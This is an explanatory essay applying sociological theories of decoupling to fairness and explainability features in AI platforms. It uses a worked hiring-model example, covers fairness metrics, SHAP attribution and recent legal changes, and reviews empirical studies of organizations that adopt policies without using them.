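# When AI ethics features become checkboxes, and how to detect it

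## Decoupling and bundled AI ethics features: the basic ideas

In the sociology of organizations, decoupling is a lasting gap between an organization's formal structure and what the organization does or achieves. Formal structure means the policies, offices, procedures and tools an organization says it has. A building firm can have a written safety policy, a safety officer and a training course, and its workers may still climb ladders without harnesses. Sociologists have studied such gaps since the 1970s in schools, hospitals, police forces and corporations.

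Companies that build or buy artificial intelligence have added formal structure of their own. Some of it is organizational, such as published principles or an ethics office, whose power depends partly on whether it can stop a release. Some of it is software that AI platform vendors offer to measure whether a model treats groups of people differently, or to show which inputs led a model to a particular output. A bundled feature is a fairness or explainability function supplied as part of a larger AI platform or product. It comes with the tools for training and hosting models, so a customer can have one without having chosen it.

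Owning the feature may or may not change how the customer's AI affects people. Critics who suspect that it changes nothing often call this ethics washing, which means signaling a commitment to ethics without acting on it. That term implies bad faith. Decoupling is a broader idea and can happen even when the people in an organization are sincere.

### Why organizations separate structure from work

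The founding argument comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Theories at the time held that organizations add departments, rules and programs to coordinate complicated work. But field research repeatedly found that people broke the rules and didn't carry out decisions, and that inspection was too vague to coordinate anything. If the structures often failed to coordinate work, there had to be another reason they kept spreading.

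Meyer and Rowan looked for the explanation outside the organization. Laws, professions, public opinion and the courts' ideas of negligence lead people to expect any proper organization to have certain structures, such as a personnel department or a safety program. Meyer and Rowan call these expectations "myths" because people assume the structures are valuable without checking results. An organization that adopts them gains legitimacy, meaning that those it depends on, such as regulators, customers and investors, accept it because it looks proper. Legitimacy brings loans, contracts and protection from awkward questions. An organization without the expected structures looks negligent and faces higher insurance premiums and greater legal liability.

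None of this requires the structure to work. Meyer and Rowan observed that econometric analyses help a firm justify its plans to investors, even though "no one may read, understand, or believe them". If a plan fails, managers can still show that they followed a prudent procedure. Meyer and Rowan made the same point about accepted technical procedures in general, whose use "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence". Fairness dashboards are now suspected of serving the same purpose, whether or not they work.

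But adopting the structures creates a problem. General rules fit particular cases badly (a mandated curriculum may be wrong for the students in the room), and rules from different sources contradict each other. An organization that enforced all the rules would do its work worse, and measuring whether they helped would create a public record of its inconsistency. It could refuse the structures, but it would lose support. Admitting that they do not fit, or promising to reform them, would concede that the present arrangement is unsound.

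The stable solution is to keep the formal structure and let the actual work diverge from it. Managers delegate to professionals without checking their work closely, goals become vague, and data on results become scarce. As Meyer and Rowan put it, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Schools play down measures of achievement. Accreditors, boards and government agencies help sustain this arrangement by accepting credentials at face value and avoiding inspections that might undermine them. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud, since participants often believe in the structure and work hard behind the scenes to make things work. They also took no position on whether decoupled organizations perform worse overall.

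They expected decoupling most where outputs are hard to evaluate, and they compared cars with high school graduates to explain why. Customers and governments can inspect each car, and a court can condemn a bad one, so the manufacturer's procedures have to produce good cars. It is harder to discredit a graduate through legal action. People who cannot judge the output rely on signs of proper procedure instead, and a school can supply those signs regardless of what happens in the classroom. How hard an output is to evaluate can also change. American schools once gave specific training that others judged by strict criteria, but over time they turned to loosely defined services judged by certification.

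The fairness of an AI hiring tool is hard to evaluate, more like the quality of a graduate than that of a car. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, and the employer rarely learns how the people it turned away would have performed. Meyer and Rowan's reasoning therefore makes fairness features strong candidates for decoupling. That conclusion should be treated with caution, because their article offers six propositions and suggests ways to test them but presents no data of its own. The difficulty of evaluating hiring is also partly a choice, since anyone with the records can count how many people from each group got through.

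### Two kinds of gap

A No Smoking sign, one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, can illustrate two kinds of decoupling. A firm needs the sign to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces it. If employees smoke beneath the sign, the firm shows policy–practice decoupling, where an organization adopts a policy or tool but does not use it, or uses it only for show. Suppose instead that the firm wants healthier staff and enforces the ban indoors, but employees smoke just as much outside and their health does not improve. This is means–ends decoupling, where an organization uses a policy or tool as intended but does not get the result it adopted it for.

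The distinction comes from Bromley and Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). They argued that researchers had treated decoupling as a gap between policy and practice, and had overlooked a more common and more damaging gap between means and ends. Demands for accountability and transparency push organizations to do what their policies say, but following a policy faithfully does not make it effective. Where the link between means and ends is hard to see, they expected organizations to add more and more monitoring. They also expected internal structures to grow more complicated, reform to continue indefinitely, and resources to be diverted from the core goals.

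Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, reviewed two decades of this research and pointed to real cases. In one, partners in a research and development consortium committed substantial resources to a joint project but missed its goal. In another, the UK police service adopted part-time working, but the number of part-time posts barely rose. The police case is hard to classify because whether the policy failed or was never properly carried out depends on what happened inside the units. Jabbouri and colleagues agree that means–ends decoupling is now the more likely problem, but they note that many studies in the field are conceptual, so the distinction between the two gaps is better supported than the claim about which is more common.

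Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) questioned whether means–ends decoupling belongs with the older idea of decoupling in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, a commentary on the concept's use in sustainability research. The doubt has some force, since a policy that fails despite honest effort might simply be a bad policy. But means–ends decoupling is still connected to Meyer and Rowan's argument through legitimacy, because an organization can keep earning approval for a measure that does not work as long as observers check only that the measure is in place. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) applies the concept to corporate social responsibility and urges researchers to examine what companies' programs do for society and the environment, not only whether companies carry them out.

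Gaps can also close through recoupling, in which a structure that was only formal comes to govern practice. For example, the firm with the ignored no-smoking sign might start sending smokers home.

### What fairness features compute

The running example is a fictional employer that uses an AI model to screen 10,000 applicants for interviews, 5,000 from group A and 5,000 from group B. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and selects those who reach 60. It selects 1,500 people from group A (30%) and 1,050 from group B (21%). The selection-rate ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, here 21 / 30 = 0.70.

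Most fairness features begin with this kind of count. *Common fairness metrics*, from the documentation of the widely known open-source toolkit Fairlearn, defines three measures. Demographic parity holds when every group has the same selection rate. Equal opportunity holds when qualified people have the same chance of selection in every group. Equalized odds also requires that unqualified people have the same chance of selection in every group. To see how the measures differ, suppose that 2,000 applicants in each group are qualified, and that the model selects 1,200 of them from group A and 840 from group B.

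| Metric | What it compares | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants selected | 30% | 21% | 9 points |
| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified applicants selected | 60% | 42% | 18 points |
| Equalized odds | Shares of qualified and of unqualified applicants selected | 60% and 10% | 42% and 7% | 18 points (the larger of 18 and 3) |

The 2,000 figure is the weak point because a real employer does not know who was truly qualified, least of all among the people it rejected. It has to use a stand-in, such as past recruiters' ratings, and if those recruiters were biased, the metric will be biased too. Demographic parity avoids this problem by ignoring qualifications, but it can therefore miss careless selection. Fairlearn quotes a textbook example in which a company hires from two groups at equal rates but chooses carefully from one and carelessly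 from the other. The company scores perfectly on demographic parity, and the carelessly chosen group later appears to perform worse.

The measures also conflict with each other. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, built eleven of them into one product for checking trained models, and AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* warns that no model can satisfy all the underlying ideas of fairness at once. Someone has to decide which of those ideas to prioritize, because the software cannot make that choice.

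The usual benchmark for the selection-rate ratio is the US four-fifths guideline of 0.80, which the employer's 0.70 fails to meet. The benchmark comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Their definition of a selection procedure is broad enough to cover AI screening tools, as the National Law Review noted. A ratio below 0.80 counts as initial evidence of discrimination but not proof, and a ratio above 0.80 does not guarantee legality. According to Fairlearn, the threshold has no validity outside US employment law.

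Even there, its standing has become uncertain. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US executive branch, concluded on June 9 that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The government's personnel office then removed references to them from federal hiring rules, effective July 31. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* expected this to have limited effect on private employers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines too. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) pointed out that employers would still face liability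 for neutral-looking policies that disproportionately harm a protected group. The 0.80 line remains a useful common benchmark, as long as people don't treat it as a definition of fairness or proof of legal compliance.

### Mitigation

A metric measures a disparity, and mitigation is a change to the data, model or decision threshold meant to reduce it. Suppose the employer's engineers find that the model marks applicants down for months out of work, and that such gaps are more common in group B. They remove that input and retrain the model. With the same 2,550 interview places to fill, the new model selects 1,400 people from group A (28%) and 1,150 from group B (23%), and the ratio rises to 0.82. Lowering the passing score for group B alone would have been simpler, but Title VII forbids employers from using different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests.

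The employer could also pass in a perverse way, by leaving group B where it was and rejecting 188 more people from group A. Group A would then have 1,312 selections and group B 1,050, a ratio of 0.80, but nobody else in group B would get an interview. Specialists call this leveling down. At least one vendor treats it as a real problem. Oracle's *Release Notes* for its own fairness toolkit record a change in April 2024 to make the mitigation function avoid such solutions.

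### Feature attribution

Explainability features instead show why a particular applicant got a particular score. The usual method is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the credit for a model's output. The best-known tool is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), an open-source library that uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.

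In this simplified example, the original model uses only two inputs, a skills test and months out of work. It gives one applicant from group B a score of 55, and the applicant is rejected because the required score is 60. The average applicant scores 50, so this applicant is 5 points above average. SHAP divides those 5 points between the two inputs by revealing them one at a time, in every possible order.

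The model's expected score is 62 if only the test result is known and 41 if only the months out of work are known. Revealing the test result first therefore gives the test +12 (from 50 to 62) and the months out of work −7 (from 62 to 55). In the other order, the months out of work get −9 (from 50 to 41) and the test gets +14 (from 41 to 55). SHAP averages the two orders, which gives +13 for the skills test and −8 for the months out of work, and these add up to the final score (50 + 13 − 8 = 55). A real model has dozens of inputs and too many orders to try, so the software usually approximates this average.

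The attribution "−8, months out of work" tells a recruiter something, but less than it may seem to. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that an attribution covers a single prediction, that it shows which inputs the model relied on but not any real relationship in the world, and that attributions alone cannot establish whether a model is fair. The −8 does not show that employment gaps are more common in group B. It also does not mean that the applicant would have scored 63 with an unbroken work history, because that depends on how the model combines the inputs. Counterfactual tools address that last question directly by searching for the smallest change that would flip the decision.

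### Where vendors bundle these features, and which products survive

The big cloud platforms were the obvious place to find these features, but two of the three largest are now withdrawing them. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify computes bias metrics and SHAP attributions for models built on its platform. AWS announced in *Clarify availability change* that it would close the product to new customers from July 30, 2026. Existing customers can keep using it but will get no new features. AWS tells everyone else to use SHAP directly and to compute the bias metrics in their own code, because it considers them "standardized arithmetic, not a library dependency". Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on March 16, 2026 and will shut it down a year later. It also directs customers to open-source libraries.

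Microsoft's documentation for the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure Machine Learning carries no notice of retirement. The dashboard combines several open-source packages: Fairlearn for group comparisons, InterpretML for explanations, and DiCE for counterfactuals. It handles models trained on tabular data and displays at most 5,000 data points, so the fictional employer would have to drop half its applicants before viewing the results. The mitigation algorithms are in separate tools. According to a moderator's reply to Smith (2025) in *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio*, Microsoft removed the explanations tab from its automated model-building service in March 2025 and sent users to the dashboard. However, the dashboard's documentation lists automatically built models as unsupported.

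Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling is relevant to the scorecard in Microsoft's product. Users can export the scorecard as a PDF, and Microsoft suggests attaching it to compliance reports or sharing it with colleagues "to build trust and get their approval". Microsoft's *Share Responsible AI insights using the Responsible AI scorecard (preview)* describes the function as a preview that the company does not recommend for production use. The scorecard could show an unwelcome number to someone with the power to act on it, but it could just as easily be filed for compliance and ignored.

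The remaining open toolkits are not equally well maintained. IBM launched AI Fairness 360 with nine mitigation algorithms (IBM Research, *Introducing AI Fairness 360*) and moved it to a Linux Foundation project in 2020 (LF AI Foundation, *3 Trusted AI Toolkits Join LF AI as Newest Incubation Projects*, 2020). Anyone can still download it, but work on it has nearly stopped. In February 2025, RepositoryStats listed April 2024 as the date of the latest release. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dated the last change to the code to December 2024, and a later snapshot showed no change for over a year. Fairlearn is more active, with a new version in June 2026 in the release list of piwheels' *fairlearn*. Downloads and releases don't measure whether practitioners use the toolkits, which is a matter for field studies.

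Monitoring and governance suites also compute fairness metrics for models already in operation. Fiddler, a commercial example, calculates the selection-rate ratio and compares it with the four-fifths threshold. According to the company's notes, its July 14, 2026 release centers instead on guardrails that catch sensitive information in the text language models handle.

The same shift has happened across the whole market. AWS now sells Bedrock Evaluations, which tests language models for accuracy, robustness and toxicity, and Bedrock Guardrails, which filters harmful content as a model runs. Oracle's toolkit gained a measure of whether a language model is more toxic when it talks about one group than another. These are worthwhile checks on what a model writes, but they don't measure who gets an interview, so an employer that screens résumés with a language model could turn on every guardrail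 and still not learn that its ratio is 0.70. AWS itself says that its language-model products do not replace bias detection for conventional predictive models.

The arithmetic is still available, and a few lines of code reproduce it. But users who could once press a button in a console now have to notice that the feature is missing, then write, test and maintain their own program from the formula in the manual.

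### The five steps

A fairness feature matters to an applicant only if the organization buys it, switches it on, reads its results and acts on them, and those actions change outcomes. The process can stop at any of these five steps.

| Step | What it takes in the example | If the sequence fails here |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | The employer obtains a platform or toolkit with a fairness feature | No decoupling, unless the employer's policy promises such checks |
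| Switched on | Staff supply data on group membership and run the metric on real applicants | Policy–practice decoupling |
| Read | Someone responsible sees the 0.70 and understands it | Policy–practice decoupling |
| Acted on | Engineers remove the employment-gap input, retrain the model and deploy it | Policy–practice decoupling |
| Outcomes changed | More people from group B get interviews and, in time, jobs | Means–ends decoupling |

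"Bought" includes downloading a free toolkit. Explanations follow the same path. A recruiter or a rejected applicant reads the explanation, and the action is to reconsider the decision.

The hardest case to classify is a number that people read but don't act on. The better test is why the employer adopted the feature. If it was meant to guide decisions about the model, then reading the number without acting on it is use for show, and the gap is between policy and practice. This holds even if the policy requires only that staff "review" fairness results every quarter, although one could argue that staff who look at the 0.70 and file it have followed the policy, and that the policy itself failed to achieve anything. The same test applies to engineers who build the retrained model, demonstrate it to a committee and never deploy it.

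The last step needs care because "outcomes" can mean several things. Retraining moved 100 interviews from group A to group B. If the interviewing managers reject all the additional group B candidates, the screening ratio has improved but hiring has not. An employer that adopted the feature to make its hiring fairer would then have means–ends decoupling, even though its dashboard shows a healthy screening ratio of 0.82.

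A release gate ties measurement to action more tightly than good intentions do, because it blocks deployment until a system passes a stated test. For instance, a gate might block any screening model with a selection-rate ratio below 0.80. That gate would have stopped the employer's original model, but it would have allowed the version that rejects 188 more people from group A and helps no one in group B.

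## Why organizations adopt ethics features

A sale is weak evidence that the customer wanted a bundled ethics feature, because the customer may have bought the product for another reason. The fictional employer might choose a cloud platform for its price and then find that it includes eleven bias metrics. The vendor made the more deliberate choice when it included the metrics because it thought customers would expect them. The pressures toward formal structure can act on the vendor, the customer or both.

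### Three pressures

DiMaggio and Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) examines why organizations in the same field become so similar. Max Weber had attributed the spread of bureaucracy largely to market competition. The paper argues that the state and the professions had since replaced competition as the driving force. It describes three pressures that make organizations alike: coercion, imitation and professional norms.

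Governments can coerce an organization into adopting ethics features, and so can any other organization it depends on. If a large bank refuses to license screening software without a bias report, the software company will produce one, even if no law requires it. DiMaggio and Powell linked this pressure to dependence on a few sources of money or other resources, so it should be strongest for a vendor with one dominant client.

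When managers are uncertain about their goals or don't understand a technology well, they copy organizations that seem successful. AI fairness involves both kinds of uncertainty, since fairness metrics conflict and few managers can judge a mitigation algorithm. A personnel director who doesn't know which metric matters can still find out which platform a respected competitor uses and choose the same one.

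Employees bring professional norms into an organization. A data scientist who learned Fairlearn at university may install it at work without being told to. A compliance officer who took the same courses as other compliance officers will expect to see a bias test on file.

The source of the pressure could affect whether anyone uses the feature after the purchase. A feature brought in by a data scientist who knows how to run it has a user from the first day, while one bought to satisfy a client's questionnaire can serve that purpose without being used. This extrapolates from DiMaggio and Powell, who proposed hypotheses but did not test them, and a single purchase can easily reflect all three pressures.

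### Early and late adopters

If early adopters choose a structure because they need it and later ones choose it because it looks proper, the two groups should differ. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker looked for such a difference in American city governments between 1880 and 1935. Their study, outlined in AcaWiki's *Institutional sources of change in the formal structure of organizations*, examined civil service reform, which replaced political patronage with formal hiring procedures.

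Civil service reform spread quickly among cities in states that required it. Elsewhere it spread gradually, and before 1915 a city's characteristics helped predict whether it would adopt the reform, which suggests that early adopters were dealing with particular local problems. Later, those characteristics stopped predicting adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that by then cities were adopting civil service rules because people had come to regard them as part of a proper city government.

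The early motives weren't purely technical. Tolbert and Zucker's later review, *Institutional Analyses of Organizations* (1994), notes that many advocates of reform came from elite families who had lost control of local office to political machines dominated by immigrants, so the reform partly solved a problem of their own.

The review also gives reason to doubt that late adoption is cynical. Building a new structure is expensive, and an organization can save money by watching others test it first. As more of them adopt it, a manager may reasonably rely less on their own judgment and more on what other organizations have chosen. Late adopters would then ignore their own circumstances, as they did in the city data, while sincerely expecting the structure to work. Tolbert and Zucker added that research up to 1994 had not established whether organizations regularly decoupled structure from their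 internal workings.

The civil service study inferred motives from who adopted and when. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell's *Customization or Conformity* (1997) also examined the consequences of adoption, using survey and archival data from more than 2,700 US hospitals. The hospitals had adopted total quality management, a set of methods for continually improving how an organization works. Early adopters customized the methods and became more efficient, while later adopters took up the standard program and gained legitimacy.

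Late adopters do seem to differ from early ones, though the evidence is better on results than on motives. But customization may matter more than timing. A hospital that adopted the program late and adapted it to its own wards might have done as well as the early adopters. This is discouraging for bundled features, which give every customer the same metrics and are easiest to leave on their default settings. To get the kind of benefit the early hospitals did, an employer would have to decide which groups and jobs to compare, and what to use as evidence that an applicant was qualified.

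Tolbert and Zucker's review also described how organizations abandon structures. Promoters, such as consultants or a new profession, can spread a structure widely before anyone has shown that it works. If its results remain hard to demonstrate, organizations tend to drop it once a newer alternative seems to offer the same benefit. The cloud vendors' move from bias metrics to language-model guardrails resembles this pattern, but falling demand for older kinds of model or the cost of maintaining the software could also explain it.

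### What investors reward

Legitimacy is more valuable to an organization if it brings in money. Westphal and Zajac (1998) tested whether it does in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, using ten years of data on more than 400 corporations. They studied long-term incentive plans, which tie a chief executive's pay to the company's performance over several years and so signal that the executive will serve the shareholders. Some companies adopted a plan but never carried it out.

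The stock market responded favorably to adoption even in those cases. Adopting a plan for show also made other reforms less likely, including ones that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board. The second finding is more worrying for anyone who hopes a weak measure will lead to a stronger one. If fairness features work the same way, an employer that announces a dashboard may face less pressure to accept an outside audit.

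The investors' reaction may have been reasonable, since they couldn't yet know whether the company would follow through and may have been betting that most companies do. Shareholders also watch executive pay closely. They may care much less about an employer's screening model, in which case the employer would have more reason to impress clients, regulators or courts.

### How courts come to accept visible structures

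The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed an account of how this happens with courts, starting from the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, summarizing her 1992 article, explains that the act outlawed discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. Many created equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies, although no statute required a particular structure. Employers could point to these as signs of good faith whether or not they prevented discrimination.

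In Edelman's later theory, legal endogeneity, the employers' idea of compliance then becomes part of the law. Employment lawyers tell clients that the structures will protect them, then make the same argument in court. Judges, many of whom once led organizations or represented large ones, come to treat the structures as evidence that an employer did not discriminate.

In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues (2011) tested the theory on 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They searched a legal database and took every fiftieth opinion in date order. Law students with at least 100 hours of training then coded whether the judge mentioned each of 45 types of structure, considered it relevant to the question of discrimination, and deferred to it. Deference meant using the structure as evidence of nondiscrimination without seriously asking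 whether it was adequate. The measure is conservative because a judge who examined a policy even briefly and found it sound did not count as deferring.

In a 2000 case, an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy told her to report harassment to her supervisor, and it did not protect her from retaliation. The judge acknowledged the reporting problem but still ruled for the company, because "any reasonable policy will do." In a 1986 case, by contrast, a power company said its rule against employing relatives had prevented it from promoting a woman married to another employee. The court found that the company had often ignored the rule for men, and ruled in her favor.

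Judges deferred more often over time. In the district courts, where cases begin, they deferred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, they deferred in no opinions before 1980 and in almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Judges deferred most when the employee had little power and when the legal question depended on something they could not observe, such as the employer's intent. This fits Meyer and Rowan's expectation that people rely on signs of proper procedure when they cannot judge the output.

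*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same sample to examine who won. Employees won at least part of their case in 43% of the opinions. Each additional structure that a judge deferred to without examining its adequacy was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the odds of such a win. That is equivalent to a fall from a 43% chance to about 20%. The drop was nearly as large as when a judge examined a structure and found it adequate.

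Judges might reach a decision first and then cite a policy to justify it. Krieger and colleagues could not rule this out, but they found the same link when they compared opinions by the same judge, so differences in judges' politics do not explain it. The link also held in a type of ruling where the law forbids judges from drawing inferences against the employee. The strength of the individual case is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because a judge who thinks a claim is weak may see little reason to examine the employer's policy, and the employee would probably have lost anyway.

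An employer could present a fairness feature as evidence in such a case, but unlike a written policy against discrimination, the feature can also produce evidence for the other side. If its dashboard computes a selection-rate ratio of 0.70, for example, the applicant's lawyer can use that figure. An employer mainly interested in legal protection might therefore want to own the feature but not run it.

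### What the law requires in December 2026

Laws can require a document (such as a notice or technical file), a procedure (such as a test or review), or a result. An employer with all the right paperwork can still break a law that requires a result. A company can meet many document and procedure requirements partly by buying software, and Edelman's theory suggests that structures for show will multiply in response to these requirements.

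| Law | Status | Main requirement | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Apply from December 2, 2027 | Risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight | Procedure and document |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Applies from January 1, 2027 | Meaningful human review | Procedure |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US lending) | In force | Specific reasons for refusing credit | Document |
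| Title VII (US hiring) | In force | No unjustified practice that disproportionately harms a protected group | Result |
| Illinois HB 3773 (hiring and employment) | In force since January 1, 2026 | No AI with discriminatory effects; notice that AI is in use | Result and document |

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lawmakers amended the act's deadlines on May 29 partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. AI in regulated products now has until August 2, 2028 to comply. Mills (2026) pointed out in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties did not change. Raposo (2026), who considers the act too demanding, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU had only given itself more time. Demand for compliance features should therefore be delayed rather than disappear.

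The EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but it sets no minimum selection-rate ratio. It also presumes that a system complies if it follows the official European standards. This comes close to writing deference into the statute, so the act's effect depends heavily on how demanding the standards turn out to be. By October 2026 only one had been published, and it covers an organization's quality management system.

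Colorado passed the best-known American state law on AI discrimination in 2024 but never put it into effect. The state repealed and replaced it on May 14, 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC* (2026), notes that the new version is narrower and that California's privacy rules on automated decisions take effect the same day. PYMNTS, in *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), interpreted the change as a shift of focus from the technology to real-world outcomes. But the duty of human review is still a procedure, and a reviewer could look at every rejection and confirm it.

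Companies are trying to influence what the Colorado law means before any judge interprets it, as Edelman's account would predict. The attorney general's office published interim draft rules in October and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations." The US Chamber of Commerce asked for a binding delay or grace period and a narrower test of when a tool materially influences a decision (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organizations asked for stronger rules.

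US lending law creates the clearest demand for explanations. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a rejected applicant is entitled to specific reasons. A lender with a complicated model needs some way to find them, and feature attribution can produce a list of reasons. The lender can meet this duty without approving any more loans. The act also bans discrimination in lending, but people disagree about how far that ban applies to models that look neutral.

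Under Title VII, a hiring practice with unequal effects can be illegal unless the employer shows that the job requires it. The federal retreat from the four-fifths guidelines does not change this rule. AI Law Tracker lists the Illinois law as in effect. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of some hiring tools but sets no passing score.

California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, are the most direct answer to the problem Edelman described. They make it relevant to a discrimination claim whether the employer tested for bias, how good the tests were, what the results were and how the employer responded. An employer that had a bias dashboard but never read it should therefore have a weak defense.

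### The practical explanation

Firms may also buy these features because they need them. When a model performs well in testing but badly in use, feature attribution can show an engineer that it relies on something irrelevant. A bank may want to find a disparity in its model's decisions before a customer's lawyer finds it. Tolbert and Zucker's point about cost supports this explanation, since managers don't usually pay for a structure they expect to be worthless. This argument is weaker for a bundled feature, which may add nothing to the bill, than for a separate monitoring product or work that takes an engineer months.

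A firm can have both practical and promotional motives for adopting an ethics feature. The engineers may want a debugging tool while the sales team wants something to mention in a brochure, and both will support the purchase. Asking managers why they bought the feature won't help much in telling these motives apart, because nearly all of them will give the practical reason.

How a firm uses an ethics feature is evidence of why it adopted it. A firm that needs attributions for debugging would probably also use them on models that outsiders won't ask about, such as one that predicts when warehouse machinery will fail, while a firm concerned with appearances would probably use them mainly on hiring and lending models. A purchase that follows a model failure also suggests a practical need, while one that follows a new law or a competitor's announcement suggests outside pressure. Timing is imperfect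 evidence, because a lawsuit over a faulty model is both a failure and a source of pressure.

In 2026, Amazon closed its bias-metric product to new customers, and the federal government backed away from the four-fifths guidelines. These changes offer a better test of why employers compute the ratio. Employers that keep computing it for their own decisions, at their own expense and with less official encouragement, probably have a use for it. If many stop, they probably computed it mainly because of the guidelines or the convenience of a ready-made tool.

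## When a feature is adopted but not used

An outsider can often find out that a company has bought a fairness tool, but rarely whether anyone uses it. The same problem held back research on policy–practice decoupling. Early evidence came mostly from case studies, which could show a gap between policy and practice in one school or college but not which organizations were most likely to have one. Share buybacks gave researchers a way around this, because the amount of stock a company buys back is recorded.

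### Measuring the gap with share buybacks

In a buyback program, a company's board authorizes it to buy a stated number of its own shares from investors. Share prices tend to rise on the announcement. But the program does not say when the purchases will happen, so the company can then buy few shares or none. Westphal and Zajac studied what 412 large and medium-sized US companies did after the announcement in *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001). Their main data cover 1985 to 1991, when investors were pressing executives to show that they served shareholders. The companies adopted 544 programs between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years.

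For each year of a program, Westphal and Zajac divided the number of shares the company bought by the number available for it to buy. The average score was 0.09, equivalent to buying 900,000 of 10 million available shares. Programs run for several years, so one year's score understates the total, but the average company had still bought only about 43% of the shares authorized under its programs from the previous ten years.

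A score like this captures partial use, which a yes-or-no question would miss. For a fairness feature, the equivalent score is the number of models tested divided by the number the organization's policy requires it to test. An employer required to test 20 models that ran its bias metrics on three of them would score 0.15.

Executives had a reason to leave programs unfinished. Buying shares uses up cash they could spend on growing the company, which tends to bring them higher pay and more prestige. Westphal and Zajac therefore expected companies to buy fewer shares when the chief executive had more power over the board. They measured that power by how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how little stock the directors owned.

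Companies with more powerful chief executives bought back fewer shares. So did companies that shared a director with a firm that had left its own buybacks unfinished, or that were linked to such a firm through the board of a financial institution. The lesson also carried over from another policy, as companies bought back fewer shares if they shared directors with firms that had adopted executive incentive plans and never used them. These links mattered more where the chief executive was powerful. A company's own record on earlier buybacks was a weaker predictor, perhaps because repeating the same tactic makes it easier to notice.

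The effects were modest. Having a chief executive one standard deviation more powerful than average was associated with about 0.4 percentage points less buying a year, compared with an average of 9%. Buying differed by about 2 percentage points between companies that shared directors with firms that had bought none of their authorized shares and companies that shared directors with firms that had bought all of them. The analysis adjusted for cash flow, debt, size and stock returns, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain the results. It is less certain that companies learned from each other, because similar companies may also choose similar directors.

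Companies in which large institutional investors held more of the stock bought back less. Buyback completion rose once companies had to disclose their purchases.

If fairness features follow the same pattern, an organization is less likely to run one when the result could constrain someone with the power to leave it off. The habit could also spread through people who have seen other organizations leave such tools unused without consequences. In the buyback study, directors brought that knowledge from other companies, and consultants or compliance officers who move between employers could do the same with AI tools.

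### Ethics programs and environmental certificates

Corporate ethics programs are a closer comparison, since their codes and training are supposed to affect how employees treat other people. *Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance* (Weaver, Treviño and Cochran, 1999) distinguished practices that are part of everyday work from practices a company can easily keep separate from it. Outside pressure encouraged the easily separated kind, while commitment from top managers encouraged both. An ethics office is therefore weak evidence of commitment, because a company that is merely under pressure may have one too. Knowing whether a manager's ethical conduct affects their appraisal would be more informative.

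Outside audits do not always ensure that an organization uses what it has adopted. ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing an organization's environmental impact. It requires procedures but sets no limit on pollution, and outside auditors certify the organizations that meet it. *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) studied nine certified organizations and found that people often followed procedures just to show that they conformed, while daily work stayed largely separate. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that certified facilities varied in how well they had implemented the standard, and that those that had implemented it well later had better environmental performance than those that had implemented it poorly.

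### Faking it and muddling through

A manager who leaves a policy unused may not be trying to deceive anyone. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms under the same pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Among firms that left the response to local managers without coordinating it, the study found both of the patterns named in its title.

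Managers faked compliance when outsiders knew much less than the firm did. They chose to adopt policies without carrying them out, based on what they thought was in their interest. Firms muddled through when outsiders wanted incompatible things. The gap between policy and practice was then unplanned, and a firm's response depended on how far its managers agreed about what outsiders expected.

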